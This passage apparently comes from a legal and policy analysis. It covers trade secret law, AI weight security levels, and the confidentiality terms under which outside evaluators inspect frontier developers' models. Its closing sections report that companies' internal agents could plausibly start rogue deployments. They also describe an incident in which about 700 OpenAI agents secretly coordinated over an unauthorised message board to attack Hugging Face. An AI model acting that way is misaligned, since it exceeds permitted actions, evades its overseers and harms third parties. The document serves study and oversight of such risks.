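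If a theft would also cost the public 4,000, a harm the example has so far left out, the best amount to spend for society would be 20·ln 50, or about 78. No threshold would get the developer to spend that much. Even if it could recover its entire loss in court, it would never spend more than 66 to keep the right to sue, because ignoring the law would cost it only 66.

### Thieves who are out of reach

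A recovery of 30 percent depends on the owner being able to identify the thief, sue and collect. Such a thief is most likely to be a rival company that hires an employee who has taken files, and even that claim can be hard to win, as xAI's failure against OpenAI shows. An owner would recover close to nothing from a foreign government.

The owner of stolen weights first has to prove who took them, and intelligence services are good at hiding that. Foreign states are also immune from lawsuits in American courts, with limited exceptions. In 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claims against Russia over the hacking of the committee's computers, including a trade secret claim, because Russia was immune. An owner that won would still have to find assets to seize, and a government that had stolen a model to use it would ignore an order to stop. A criminal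 case does not solve the problem of proof either. Prosecutors had Linwei Ding in court but could not prove that Ding meant to help the Chinese government.

If the developer in the example could recover only 1 percent of its loss, no threshold would get it to spend more than about 49. If it could recover nothing, the law would not affect its spending. Amateur hackers and criminal gangs rarely have $300 million to pay in damages, so the law adds little reason to guard against them either. Trade secret law therefore mainly rewards precautions against departing employees and business rivals. Some of those precautions also help against spies, since a foreign service may recruit an employee, but the law adds little reason to buy the expensive defences that only a state attacker makes necessary.

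### RAND's five security levels

Developers and policy researchers often describe weight security on a five-level scale. Sella Nevo and colleagues introduced it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and asked which attackers could carry out which attacks. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, gives the number of distinct kinds of attack as 38.

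Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. SL3 should stop organised criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the world's leading state hacking services, and SL5 should withstand their top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes SL5 attackers as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

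RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them needs very little else to use the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a stolen model takes only modest computing power and knowledge of the architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets. A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, so a defender has a better chance of noticing someone copying them out. Most researchers need to use the weights without reading the whole file, so a developer can give them tools that run or modify the model but can't export it.

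A court asks whether the owner's precautions were worth their cost, while RAND's scale rates how likely they are to stop a particular attacker. A developer could therefore satisfy a jury and still be easy for an intelligence service to steal from. Google's fairly ordinary corporate security apparently met the legal standard for some of the documents in Ding's case, though those documents were not model weights.

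No court has said that the law requires SL2. A court could demand more than SL2 for weights, particularly measures such as restricted interfaces that cost little relative to the loss they prevent. A court probably would not demand SL5, because *du Pont* does not require owners to build a fortress, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, argues that SL5 would be prohibitively expensive for any single company.

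Algorithmic secrets need a separate scale of security levels because they aren't contained in one file. A visitor can learn an important idea from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 kinds of attack on these secrets and defines five security levels that parallel those for weights. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know a complete method. The two lowest levels mostly extend normal corporate practice. The two highest could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of those measures might need government help and years of preparation.

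Trade secret law may matter more for these methods than for weights, because the person who leaks a method is often an employee moving to a rival that can pay damages. Compartmentalisation is the kind of restriction that Lemley thought slowed innovation, and researchers who can't discuss their work with each other will probably do worse research. But a laboratory that relies on lawsuits instead has to prove what a competitor did with an idea.

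### What developers say they meet

Google's clearest public statement about its security puts the company near the bottom of RAND's scale. AI Frontiers quotes Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 as saying that it had "been aligned with RAND SL2". Google has released much stronger models since, so this is weak evidence about its security now. AI Frontiers adds that outsiders can't tell exactly which level any frontier company has reached.

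Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying security to tests for dangerous capabilities and reducing the number of people who can access weights on their own authority. Researchers would do their normal work through interfaces, which the company could then harden. The stated aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

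In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls its ASL-3 protections. An earlier description of the planned controls, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes on its policy page and described as non-binding, gives an idea of what the security half involves. Staff would get temporary access to weights only with a stated reason, a hardware authentication device and a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake weights as bait, which would set off an alarm if anyone touched them.

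In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. RAND included insiders among the threats at SL3, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent despite their similar names. Anthropic may have been honestly admitting what it could not yet stop, but the exclusion leaves a considerable gap, because the usual defendant in a trade secret case is an employee with legitimate access.

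Anthropic says that more dangerous models would probably call for security roughly in line with SL4. Its two examples are a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons and one that can automate AI research. But it presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the previous policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that pausing while competitors continue could make the world less safe. Its own plan includes ambitious research projects, launched by April 2026, on defending against the best-resourced attackers.

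In their published statements, neither Google nor Anthropic unconditionally promises to reach SL4 or SL5. If RAND's scale is right, a determined state can overcome far stronger security than either company has unconditionally promised. AI Frontiers also reports that in 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

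### Other reasons to guard weights

The prospect of losing a large part of their business gives developers a strong motive to secure model weights, even if they expect to win nothing in court. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the training cost of commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars, and AI Frontiers reported later that year that the largest runs were approaching $1 billion. A rival with the weights could offer the same service without paying for the training.

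However, commercial losses from stolen secrets may be smaller than this suggests. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) studied listed companies named as victims in federal trade secret prosecutions and found only a small effect on their performance. Cases that reach a prosecutor may be unusual, because the owner has discovered the theft and may have stopped the thief from using what was taken. Most of the companies also had other products and assets, so a laboratory that sells access to one leading model may have more to lose.

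The larger problem is that the developer's loss is only part of the harm from a theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely. The developer would not bear the losses from a terrorist attack planned with a stolen model, or from a shift in military power. AI Frontiers lists further reasons companies may spend too little on security. Strict isolation slows research and puts off talented staff, and a company that fixes a flaw in widely used open-source software shares the benefit with competitors that paid nothing.

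In their safety policies, the developers try to account for wider harms. These policies can change quickly, as Anthropic's did, because a company can usually rewrite its own commitments. Government pressure is another motive for improving security. The US government's AI Action Plan treats security as important to American leadership in AI and calls for federal agencies to share what they know about AI vulnerabilities. A developer that wants government contracts, or wants to avoid stricter regulation, has reason to take such requests seriously. Governments can also give developers intelligence about who is trying to break in, which trade secret law can't.

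Some legislatures have gone further and required developers to secure their weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices the developer uses to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that describes modest security and delivers it has complied. The penalty for a violation cannot exceed $1 million, a small sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

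The European duty is more specific. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models from unauthorised access, release or theft. Companies may sign the accompanying Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply. Under the Code, they should define security goals in light of foreseeable threats, then use measures such as encryption, access controls, protection against insiders and simulated attacks. The Code also covers models that copy themselves out of the developer's control, a threat that trade secret law was not written for.

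A regulator can enforce these duties before anybody steals anything. Under trade secret law, an owner that neglects security breaks no rule but loses a claim it might have brought later. The duties could also affect trade secret cases indirectly, because a defendant accused of stealing weights could point out that the developer had failed to follow its own published framework, and a jury might well find that persuasive. Developers that promise strong security would then have to do more to keep trade secret protection, which would also give them a reason to promise less.

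### What empirical studies have measured

No published study appears to isolate the effect of trade secret law on security spending, at AI developers or at companies in general. Economists have studied related behaviour, and their results fit Lemley's account somewhat better than the argument that the law makes companies guard their information more closely.

Rønde's *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (2001) used a theoretical model to show that weak legal protection can lead a company to limit how many employees know a secret, even if this makes production less efficient. In the model, the company profits more from giving employees different pieces of information than from giving some employees more than others. Dividing information this way closely resembles the compartmentalisation that RAND's researchers recommend for algorithmic secrets.

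*Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* (Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach, 2025) tested the idea using the fact that American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in different years. It compared companies before and after their state adopted the Act with companies in states that had not yet done so. The share of a company's sites connected to its central management software rose after adoption, and it rose more at companies for which a leak would be more costly.

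Wider access to information helps a company make better decisions, though it may make the company's secrets less secure. If an AI developer responded to stronger legal protection in the same way, it would let more employees see valuable information, and any of them could leak it. But a company that connects its offices to a shared system could also improve its monitoring, which the study does not measure.

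The federal statute of 2016 affected what companies say about trade secrets in their annual reports. Hussinger (2026), in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, analysed the reports of 7,590 listed American companies between 2011 and 2023. Because the law applied everywhere at once, Hussinger compared industries in which trade secrets had already been important with those in which they had not. After the law passed, mentions of trade secrets rose more in the industries where they had already been important. Among companies that already mentioned trade secrets, the increase was confined to services, while first-time mentions rose in both services and manufacturing. These findings do not show that the law made anyone's secrets safer, because a company can mention trade secrets in its annual report without improving its security.

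The studies by Andreicovici and colleagues and by Hussinger also examine changes to trade secret law as a whole. Isolating the effect of the secrecy requirement would require comparing similar companies that had similar legal remedies but whose courts demanded different precautions. That comparison would be very hard to make for model weights, because there are few frontier developers and several of the largest are based in California, under the same state and federal law.

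## Whether showing a secret to an evaluator ends its protection

A developer can normally show an evaluator a trade secret without losing legal protection for it, as long as the evaluator has a duty to keep it confidential. If the evaluator has no such duty, a court may find that the developer failed to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, even if the evaluator never told anyone. Trade secret law therefore gives developers a good reason to ask evaluators for a confidentiality agreement, but little reason to refuse them access.

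### Sharing with and without a duty of confidence

Companies often have to share secrets to do business. Rockwell sent its printing press drawings to outside machine shops, and Judge Posner still let its trade secret claim go ahead. In *VBS v. Nutrivita* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states held that giving a secret to third parties does not undermine a claim if they receive it "on an understanding of confidentiality". The same court held in *InteliClear v. ETC* (2020) that a software company had taken reasonable measures by encrypting its source code and requiring its licensees to agree to confidentiality.

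A company that shares a secret without a confidentiality agreement can lose its trade secret claim, as happened in *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 2022. Turret Labs made a program for scheduling air cargo shipments and paying the fees, and it let Lufthansa's American cargo business decide who could use it. Turret Labs alleged that CargoSprint got into the program by posing as a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges shipping for others, and then built a copy. Turret Labs listed precautions including servers in monitored cages and passwords that only Lufthansa could approve, but it never alleged that Lufthansa or any other user had promised to keep the software confidential.

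The judges upheld the dismissal of the case at its earliest stage. They called the secured servers "largely irrelevant" because Lufthansa could let somebody in to see what the program did and copy it. They also cited *Farmers Edge v. Farmobile* (2020), in which another appeals court rejected the claim of a company that had shared its information with a third party who had no duty to protect it.

*Turret Labs* is not binding precedent, and its reasoning concerns software whose secret is mostly what it does, which every user can see. Using a model does not reveal its weights or training recipe in the same way. A court can also infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances, without a written contract. Still, a developer would be foolish to show an evaluator its training methods and rely on a court to infer the duty later, since a written agreement costs very little.

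A secret can also lose protection when the confidentiality agreement expires. In *ECT International v. Zwerlein* (1999), a software company's contract required an employee to keep its secrets for only one year after leaving. A Wisconsin appeals court rejected the company's trade secret claim, reasoning that the company had shown it no longer needed protection after that year. A federal judge in New York reached a similar result in *Structured Capital Solutions v. Commerzbank* (2016), where the agreements covering a financial structure had expired. Another court might decide differently, but a developer can avoid the problem by making the evaluator's duty of confidentiality last as long as the information remains secret.

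An owner can also lose protection for a secret by not following its own confidentiality agreement. Convolve, which developed computer disk drive technology, had agreed with Seagate to confirm in writing within twenty days that anything it disclosed orally was confidential, but it often failed to do so. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a federal appeals court held that Seagate had no duty to protect the information Convolve had not confirmed. A similar clause would work poorly for an evaluator who spends months in a developer's offices and learns things in casual conversation.

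### How the rule applies to evaluators

The question is easiest when the evaluator signs a suitable confidentiality agreement before testing. The developer then discloses the secret in confidence, so the secret keeps its legal status. The agreement should also bind the evaluator's staff and subcontractors, because the confidentiality obligation missing in *Turret Labs* was between Lufthansa and the people it gave access to.

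An embedded evaluator may later take a job with a rival developer. The duty of confidence continues after the move, and any trade secrets the evaluator remembers are still trade secrets. The practical risk is much greater than the legal one. The federal statute does not let a judge stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know, and California generally refuses to enforce promises not to work for a competitor. The evaluator may use a secret without intending to, perhaps by advising the new employer not to try an approach that failed at the first developer. A developer that suspected this would have trouble proving it, as xAI did in its case against OpenAI. But developers already face the same risk with every researcher who resigns, and most of those researchers know far more than an evaluator does.

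A published report can end a secret completely. Suppose a developer tells an evaluator how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, so that the evaluator can look for weaknesses, and the evaluator's report then describes the training method. If the developer approved the report, it has given up secrecy for whatever the report describes, but not for the details left out. If the developer did not approve it, the evaluator is liable, but the developer can't stop competitors from using the method once it is generally known, and a small evaluator may be unable to pay for the loss.

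This gives developers a legitimate reason to read a report before it comes out, but it does not justify removing whatever they like. An evaluator can usually report that a model helped with 40 percent of a set of dangerous requests without revealing anything about how the developer built it. Even when a finding concerns a flawed training method, the evaluator can often describe the flaw in general terms.

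A member of the public who tests a model through a paid account has usually made no promise of confidentiality beyond accepting the terms of use, which may not create a duty of confidence. This testing gives the tester only what the developer already sells to everyone. Lerner and Passamaneck (2024), in *Untangling The Legal Complexities Of Trade Secrets And AI*, note that publicly disclosing a model's outputs prevents those outputs from being trade secrets. Even if a tester breaks the terms of use, the weights and the training recipe remain as secret as before.

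### What a contract can fix

Developers might refuse an evaluator for at least three reasons. They may fear losing a secret's legal protection, fear a leak, or not want anyone to publish embarrassing results.

A good contract removes almost all of the risk that showing a secret to an evaluator will end its legal protection. Such a contract identifies the confidential information, covers what the evaluator learns in conversation, binds everyone who will see the information and doesn't expire while the information is still secret. A developer that says trade secret law prevents it from showing anything to outsiders is therefore wrong, or at least relying on extremely cautious legal advice.

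A contract only reduces the risk of a leak. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a dishonest evaluator, but it won't stop a hacker who breaks into the evaluator's computers. How much this matters depends on the secret. A developer has good reason to keep a frontier model's weights on its own machines, but an evaluator who reads an internal test report in a locked room creates much less risk.

Embarrassment is different because a contract can prevent it only by stopping the evaluator from publishing. A bad test result is often not a trade secret under American law, but the parties can agree to keep almost anything confidential, and a developer can say it needs such an agreement to protect its secrets.

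Outsiders often find it hard to tell which reason is the real one. One partial test is to offer stricter security, such as having the evaluator work only on the developer's computers. This should make the developer more willing to give access if it is worried about leaks, but not if it is worried about publicity. The test can fail when the developer thinks even the stricter arrangement is unsafe.

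### Secret algorithms in criminal cases

Courts have dealt with a similar conflict in criminal cases. Companies sell software that helps convict or sentence people, and often refuse to reveal how it works.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge use a program that the defence could not inspect. Eric Loomis, charged in connection with a drive-by shooting, denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included high scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed each factor because it considered this a trade secret.

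Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court disagreed, partly because he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the scores. It held that a judge could consider the scores but could not let them determine the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including the company's secrecy about its method. These warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't help anyone find a mistake in the program. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

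The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey took the opposite approach five years later in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett near the scene of a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The DNA on the guns was too poor for traditional analysis, so prosecutors turned to a company called Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, compares the probability of the DNA data if a suspect contributed to the sample with the probability if an unrelated person did. It linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so that an expert could check whether TrueAllele did what the company claimed.

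Cybergenetics offered access on these terms:

1. An expert hired by the defence could inspect the code at a time and place chosen by the company. The expert could have no commercial, research or employment interest in a competing product.
2. A company representative would supervise the whole visit, and cameras would record it.
3. The expert would leave phones and tablets outside and read the code on an isolated computer that did not accept storage devices.
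4. The expert could take notes only by hand, and would have to give them to the company.
5. A breach would bring an automatic fine of $1 million, and the expert would accept responsibility for any other legal and financial consequences.

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He used the estimate to argue that the code was not useful to the defence, but the appeals court thought it showed that the company's offer was useless. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that a proper review required running the program, using software tools and consulting specialists in other fields. He also doubted that any expert would accept the liability terms.

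The defence proposed its own court order. The expert would still use an isolated computer supplied by Cybergenetics, and nobody with a commercial or employment interest in competing software could see the code. But the expert could use the necessary software, make notes and copy short passages or screenshots into a report. The lawyers would file everything under seal, and anyone who deliberately broke the order could face civil and criminal penalties.

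The company later dropped the demand for the expert's notes, and the prosecution agreed to replace the private agreement with a court order. The parties still could not agree on the financial penalty or the inspection terms. The prosecution also wanted the defence to buy insurance with $3 million of coverage. The trial judge refused to order disclosure, and the defence appealed.

The appeals court reversed. It accepted that the source code was a trade secret but wrote, "Hiding the source code is not the answer." A defendant must show a particular need for the code. A judge then considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how well a protective order could safeguard the secret, and anything else unusual about the case. The court found that Pickett had met this test.

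The judges left the exact terms of the protective order to the trial judge but gave some guidance. They had found no other order for source code with an automatic fine like the one Cybergenetics wanted. A federal court in northern California that handles many valuable patent disputes had published a model order that included no such fine and let experts print parts of the code. The judges warned that handwritten notes could be impractical. They said a protective order needed "teeth", which the possibility of contempt of court could provide, and told the trial judge to keep the power to enforce the order.

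The decision relied partly on outside inspections of similar programs. A review of FST, a New York City program, found that it sometimes removed data from its calculations without telling the user. The court also cited errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but acknowledged that they were first found through testing rather than by reading the code. STRmix (2021) said that several briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly. FST is therefore the better evidence that some mistakes are hard to find without the source code.

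*Pickett* is still a minority view. The judges counted eighteen courts that had rejected independent review of TrueAllele's code, though they criticised those courts for relying heavily on Perlin's testimony and on studies in which Perlin or Cybergenetics had taken part. The ruling also depends on a defendant's right to a fair trial, and a safety evaluator has no comparable right to see an AI developer's secrets. But the case shows that a company can let a critical outside expert inspect its most valuable code without losing its legal claim to secrecy.

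### Inspecting training data in the copyright suits

AI developers have already had to show some of their secrets to opponents in lawsuits. Authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI for copying their work to train its models, and they want to know which texts it used. Cho (2024) reported in *OpenAI Training Data to Be Inspected in Authors’ Copyright Cases* that a September 2024 agreement would give outsiders access to the company's training data for the first time. A magistrate judge adopted the agreement, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

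Futurism and TechStory described how an inspection would work:

1. The authors' representatives go to OpenAI's San Francisco office, show identification, sign a visitors' log and sign a confidentiality agreement.
2. They enter a secure room without phones, cameras or computers of their own.
3. They read the data on a computer with no connection to the internet or any other network.
4. They can take notes on a computer that OpenAI provides, but they can't copy any training data into the notes.
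5. At the end of each day, they transfer the notes to another device while OpenAI's staff watch.

Anthropic agreed to similar terms with a group of authors who had sued it. Their agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), adds that Anthropic would supply a directory of the data and common tools for searching and analysing it, and that the authors could ask for more software. Anthropic could watch the inspection only from outside the room, and only to prevent unauthorised copying. If the authors wanted extracts for a court filing, they would save them in a special folder. Anthropic would then have five business days to hand over the extracts or object, and a judge could settle any dispute.

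OpenAI's source code is subject to similar rules in the authors' New York cases under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which a magistrate judge signed in March. The authors' side can show the code to its outside lawyers and up to three outside experts, who can print a reasonable amount but no more than 50 consecutive pages. They have to lock up the printouts and record who has looked at the code. After the case ends, they have 60 days to return or destroy the material, apart from some archived legal papers. The duty of confidence has no expiry date, so it avoids the problem in *ECT*.

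Under the New York order's conflict-of-interest rules, the authors' lawyers must also check that an expert has never worked or consulted for a direct competitor of the company whose material the expert will see, and does not expect to. Almost any company that sells AI models, tools or services counts as a competitor. To use an expert with such a connection, the lawyers must identify the expert and explain the connection, and the company then has ten days to ask the court to block the disclosure. A similar rule would reduce the risk that an embedded evaluator takes secrets to a rival. But it could also exclude many of the people best able to evaluate a frontier model, since they often gained their experience at a competitor.

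In the newspapers' cases, the concern is that in-house lawyers might use secret information in their employer's business. The *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York lets each side choose up to five in-house lawyers to see highly confidential documents, provided their role wouldn't let them use the documents to make competitive or editorial decisions. An evaluation company that also advises AI developers could similarly separate its evaluators from its advisers.

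Strict rules can make an inspection too difficult to be useful. In one of the California cases, book authors wanted all of English Colang, a dataset OpenAI had used to build GPT-4. The dataset was apparently hard to navigate under the inspection rules, according to *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025), from the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains that OpenAI argued its "20,000-word solution" was a reasonable compromise and that producing the whole dataset would put the data on a less secure system. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to hand over the entire dataset, which the authors had called "central" to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit (Correct)* (2025). Illman also required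 both sides to file a new security protocol and let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record.

These arrangements suit people who need to search files. Safety evaluators often need to run thousands of tests on a model and change their plans as results come in, and having to request each new tool five days in advance would slow them down. But the arrangements would work fairly well for reading internal test reports, training records or safety plans.

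### Explaining a secret algorithm in the European Union

European law gives people affected by automated decisions a right to some explanation, even when the company claims a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to ask how the assessment worked.

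The EU Court of Justice held that the company had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, which personal data it had used to reach the result and how it had used them. It did not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not count as an explanation. The company could, for example, tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result.

If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see. The Court also held that a country can't adopt a rule that trade secrets always defeat the customer's request, because an authority or judge has to weigh the competing interests in each case.

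This is more than Loomis got but less than Pickett got. The authority or court sees the secret and the customer may see only part of it, so the company doesn't have to trust the customer with its methods. But the customer learns only why the company made one decision. Evaluating an AI model usually requires a broader inspection, one that can show whether the algorithm works well for everyone.

### Protective orders without a judge

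A developer can object that these examples prove little about private evaluations, because protective orders depend on a judge's power to punish. Under the New York order, anyone who deliberately breaks the rules can face contempt of court, and the court keeps the power to enforce them after the case ends. If an evaluator breaks a private contract, the developer has to sue, prove its case and hope that the evaluator can pay. Many evaluators are small organisations that could not pay for the loss of a frontier model's weights.

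This objection is reasonable and helps explain Cybergenetics' million-dollar fine. A company without a judge's help may try to write its own punishment into the contract. But a fine large enough to reassure a developer could bankrupt a small evaluator after one careless mistake, so the most independent evaluators might refuse to sign.

Private agreements offer some protection, though. A developer that learns of a planned leak can ask a court for an order to stop it, and anyone who breaks that order can be held in contempt. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime. Many developers already rely on private contracts to protect some of their most valuable secrets, because they run their models in other companies' data centres. Compared with an evaluator, those companies usually have more money and a long business relationship to lose, but they also have much deeper access.

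The threat of punishment does not stop accidents. During Apple's patent litigation against Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers missed some of Apple's confidential licensing terms when redacting an expert report, then sent the report to Samsung employees. The court had issued a protective order and later made the lawyers pay some of the resulting costs, but the employees had already received the terms. Isolated computers, bans on phones and limits on copying do more to prevent such mistakes, and a developer and an evaluator can agree to all of them without going to court.

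It is much harder for a private agreement to replace a judge's power to make the developer cooperate. OpenAI handed over the English Colang dataset because Illman ordered it to. A party to the New York cases can challenge a claim that a document is confidential and have a judge decide. An evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill can ask for better terms, but if the developer refuses, the evaluator can only accept the terms offered or go without access.

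## What evaluators' confidentiality agreements allow

An evaluator usually has to sign an agreement about what it can see and publish before a developer shares non-public information. The earliest agreements were strict. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined GPT-4 and Claude before OpenAI and Anthropic released them in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, these were informal pilots, "all under NDA", and METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

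By late 2026, evaluators could normally publish their conclusions, even unfavourable ones, but the developer could still remove much of the evidence behind them. Few of the contracts are public, so most of what outsiders know comes from evaluators' accounts of their own terms.

### The main clauses

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to place staff inside OpenAI as embedded evaluators. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives one of the fullest descriptions of what an evaluator's confidentiality agreement allows. Many of the terms resemble those in other agreements.

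The scope clause sets which questions the evaluator will try to answer. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to find out whether its models deceive people, manipulate them or engage in reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An evaluator hired to judge those tests may never get to ask whether OpenAI acts on the results. A developer can therefore use the scope clause to keep an evaluator away from an awkward subject without claiming that anything is secret.

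The access clause will let staff at Transluce, the evaluator, use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning traces. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this reveals very little confidential information and gives OpenAI a reason to grant sensible requests.

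Evaluators get access for a fixed period, six weeks in Transluce's case. Their duty of confidentiality normally has to last much longer, because a company that lets the duty expire may lose its trade secret, as the software company in *ECT* did.

Some evaluators take no payment from the companies whose models they evaluate. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide devices and a place to work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations but does accept access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though an evaluator that relies on free computing still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides it.

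The clauses on publication matter most to people outside the agreement. A right of review lets a developer read a draft and comment on it, a right of approval lets it block the report, and a right of redaction lets it remove particular information. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Non-public information is a far wider category than trade secrets. For example, the number of people who check a model's safety alerts at weekends is non-public, but it would be hard to argue that a competitor could profit from knowing it.

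Transluce also can't publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it first raises the problem with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee. It can also go to the committee directly.

Finally, agreements include terms meant to keep evaluators from taking what they learn to a competitor. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before taking a conflicting job. A long wait might not be enforceable against an individual evaluator under California's rule on such promises. It is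 probably easier for the evaluator's employer to promise not to send the same person to a rival.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, METR persuaded four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to show it confidential information for a single public report. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

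METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, describes how the companies reviewed the findings:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how the company used and monitored AI internally.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
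4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, although METR had needed a company's approval to publish under some earlier agreements. METR sent them the draft to notify them and made only minor changes in response, to correct errors or add information. The new terms allowed METR to publish the uncomfortable conclusion that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though they could not make them very hard to shut down.

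The agreement also let any company leave without the public finding out, as long as it left before approving the release of any of its information. Suppose a fifth company had joined, then left after METR found that the company's agents could switch off their own monitoring. Readers would have seen a report about the other four and had no reason to suspect that a fifth had taken part. The companies with the worst results have the most to gain from leaving, so letting them leave unannounced can make the industry look safer than it is.

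Each company could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and that some interesting supporting details had been redacted without mention.

METR acknowledged pressures that did not come from its contracts. It depends on good relationships with the companies, and this affected both the silent exit option and how hard it argued over redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader of the report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right, at least while no law requires the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions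 and has called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

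They agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute to their behaviour?

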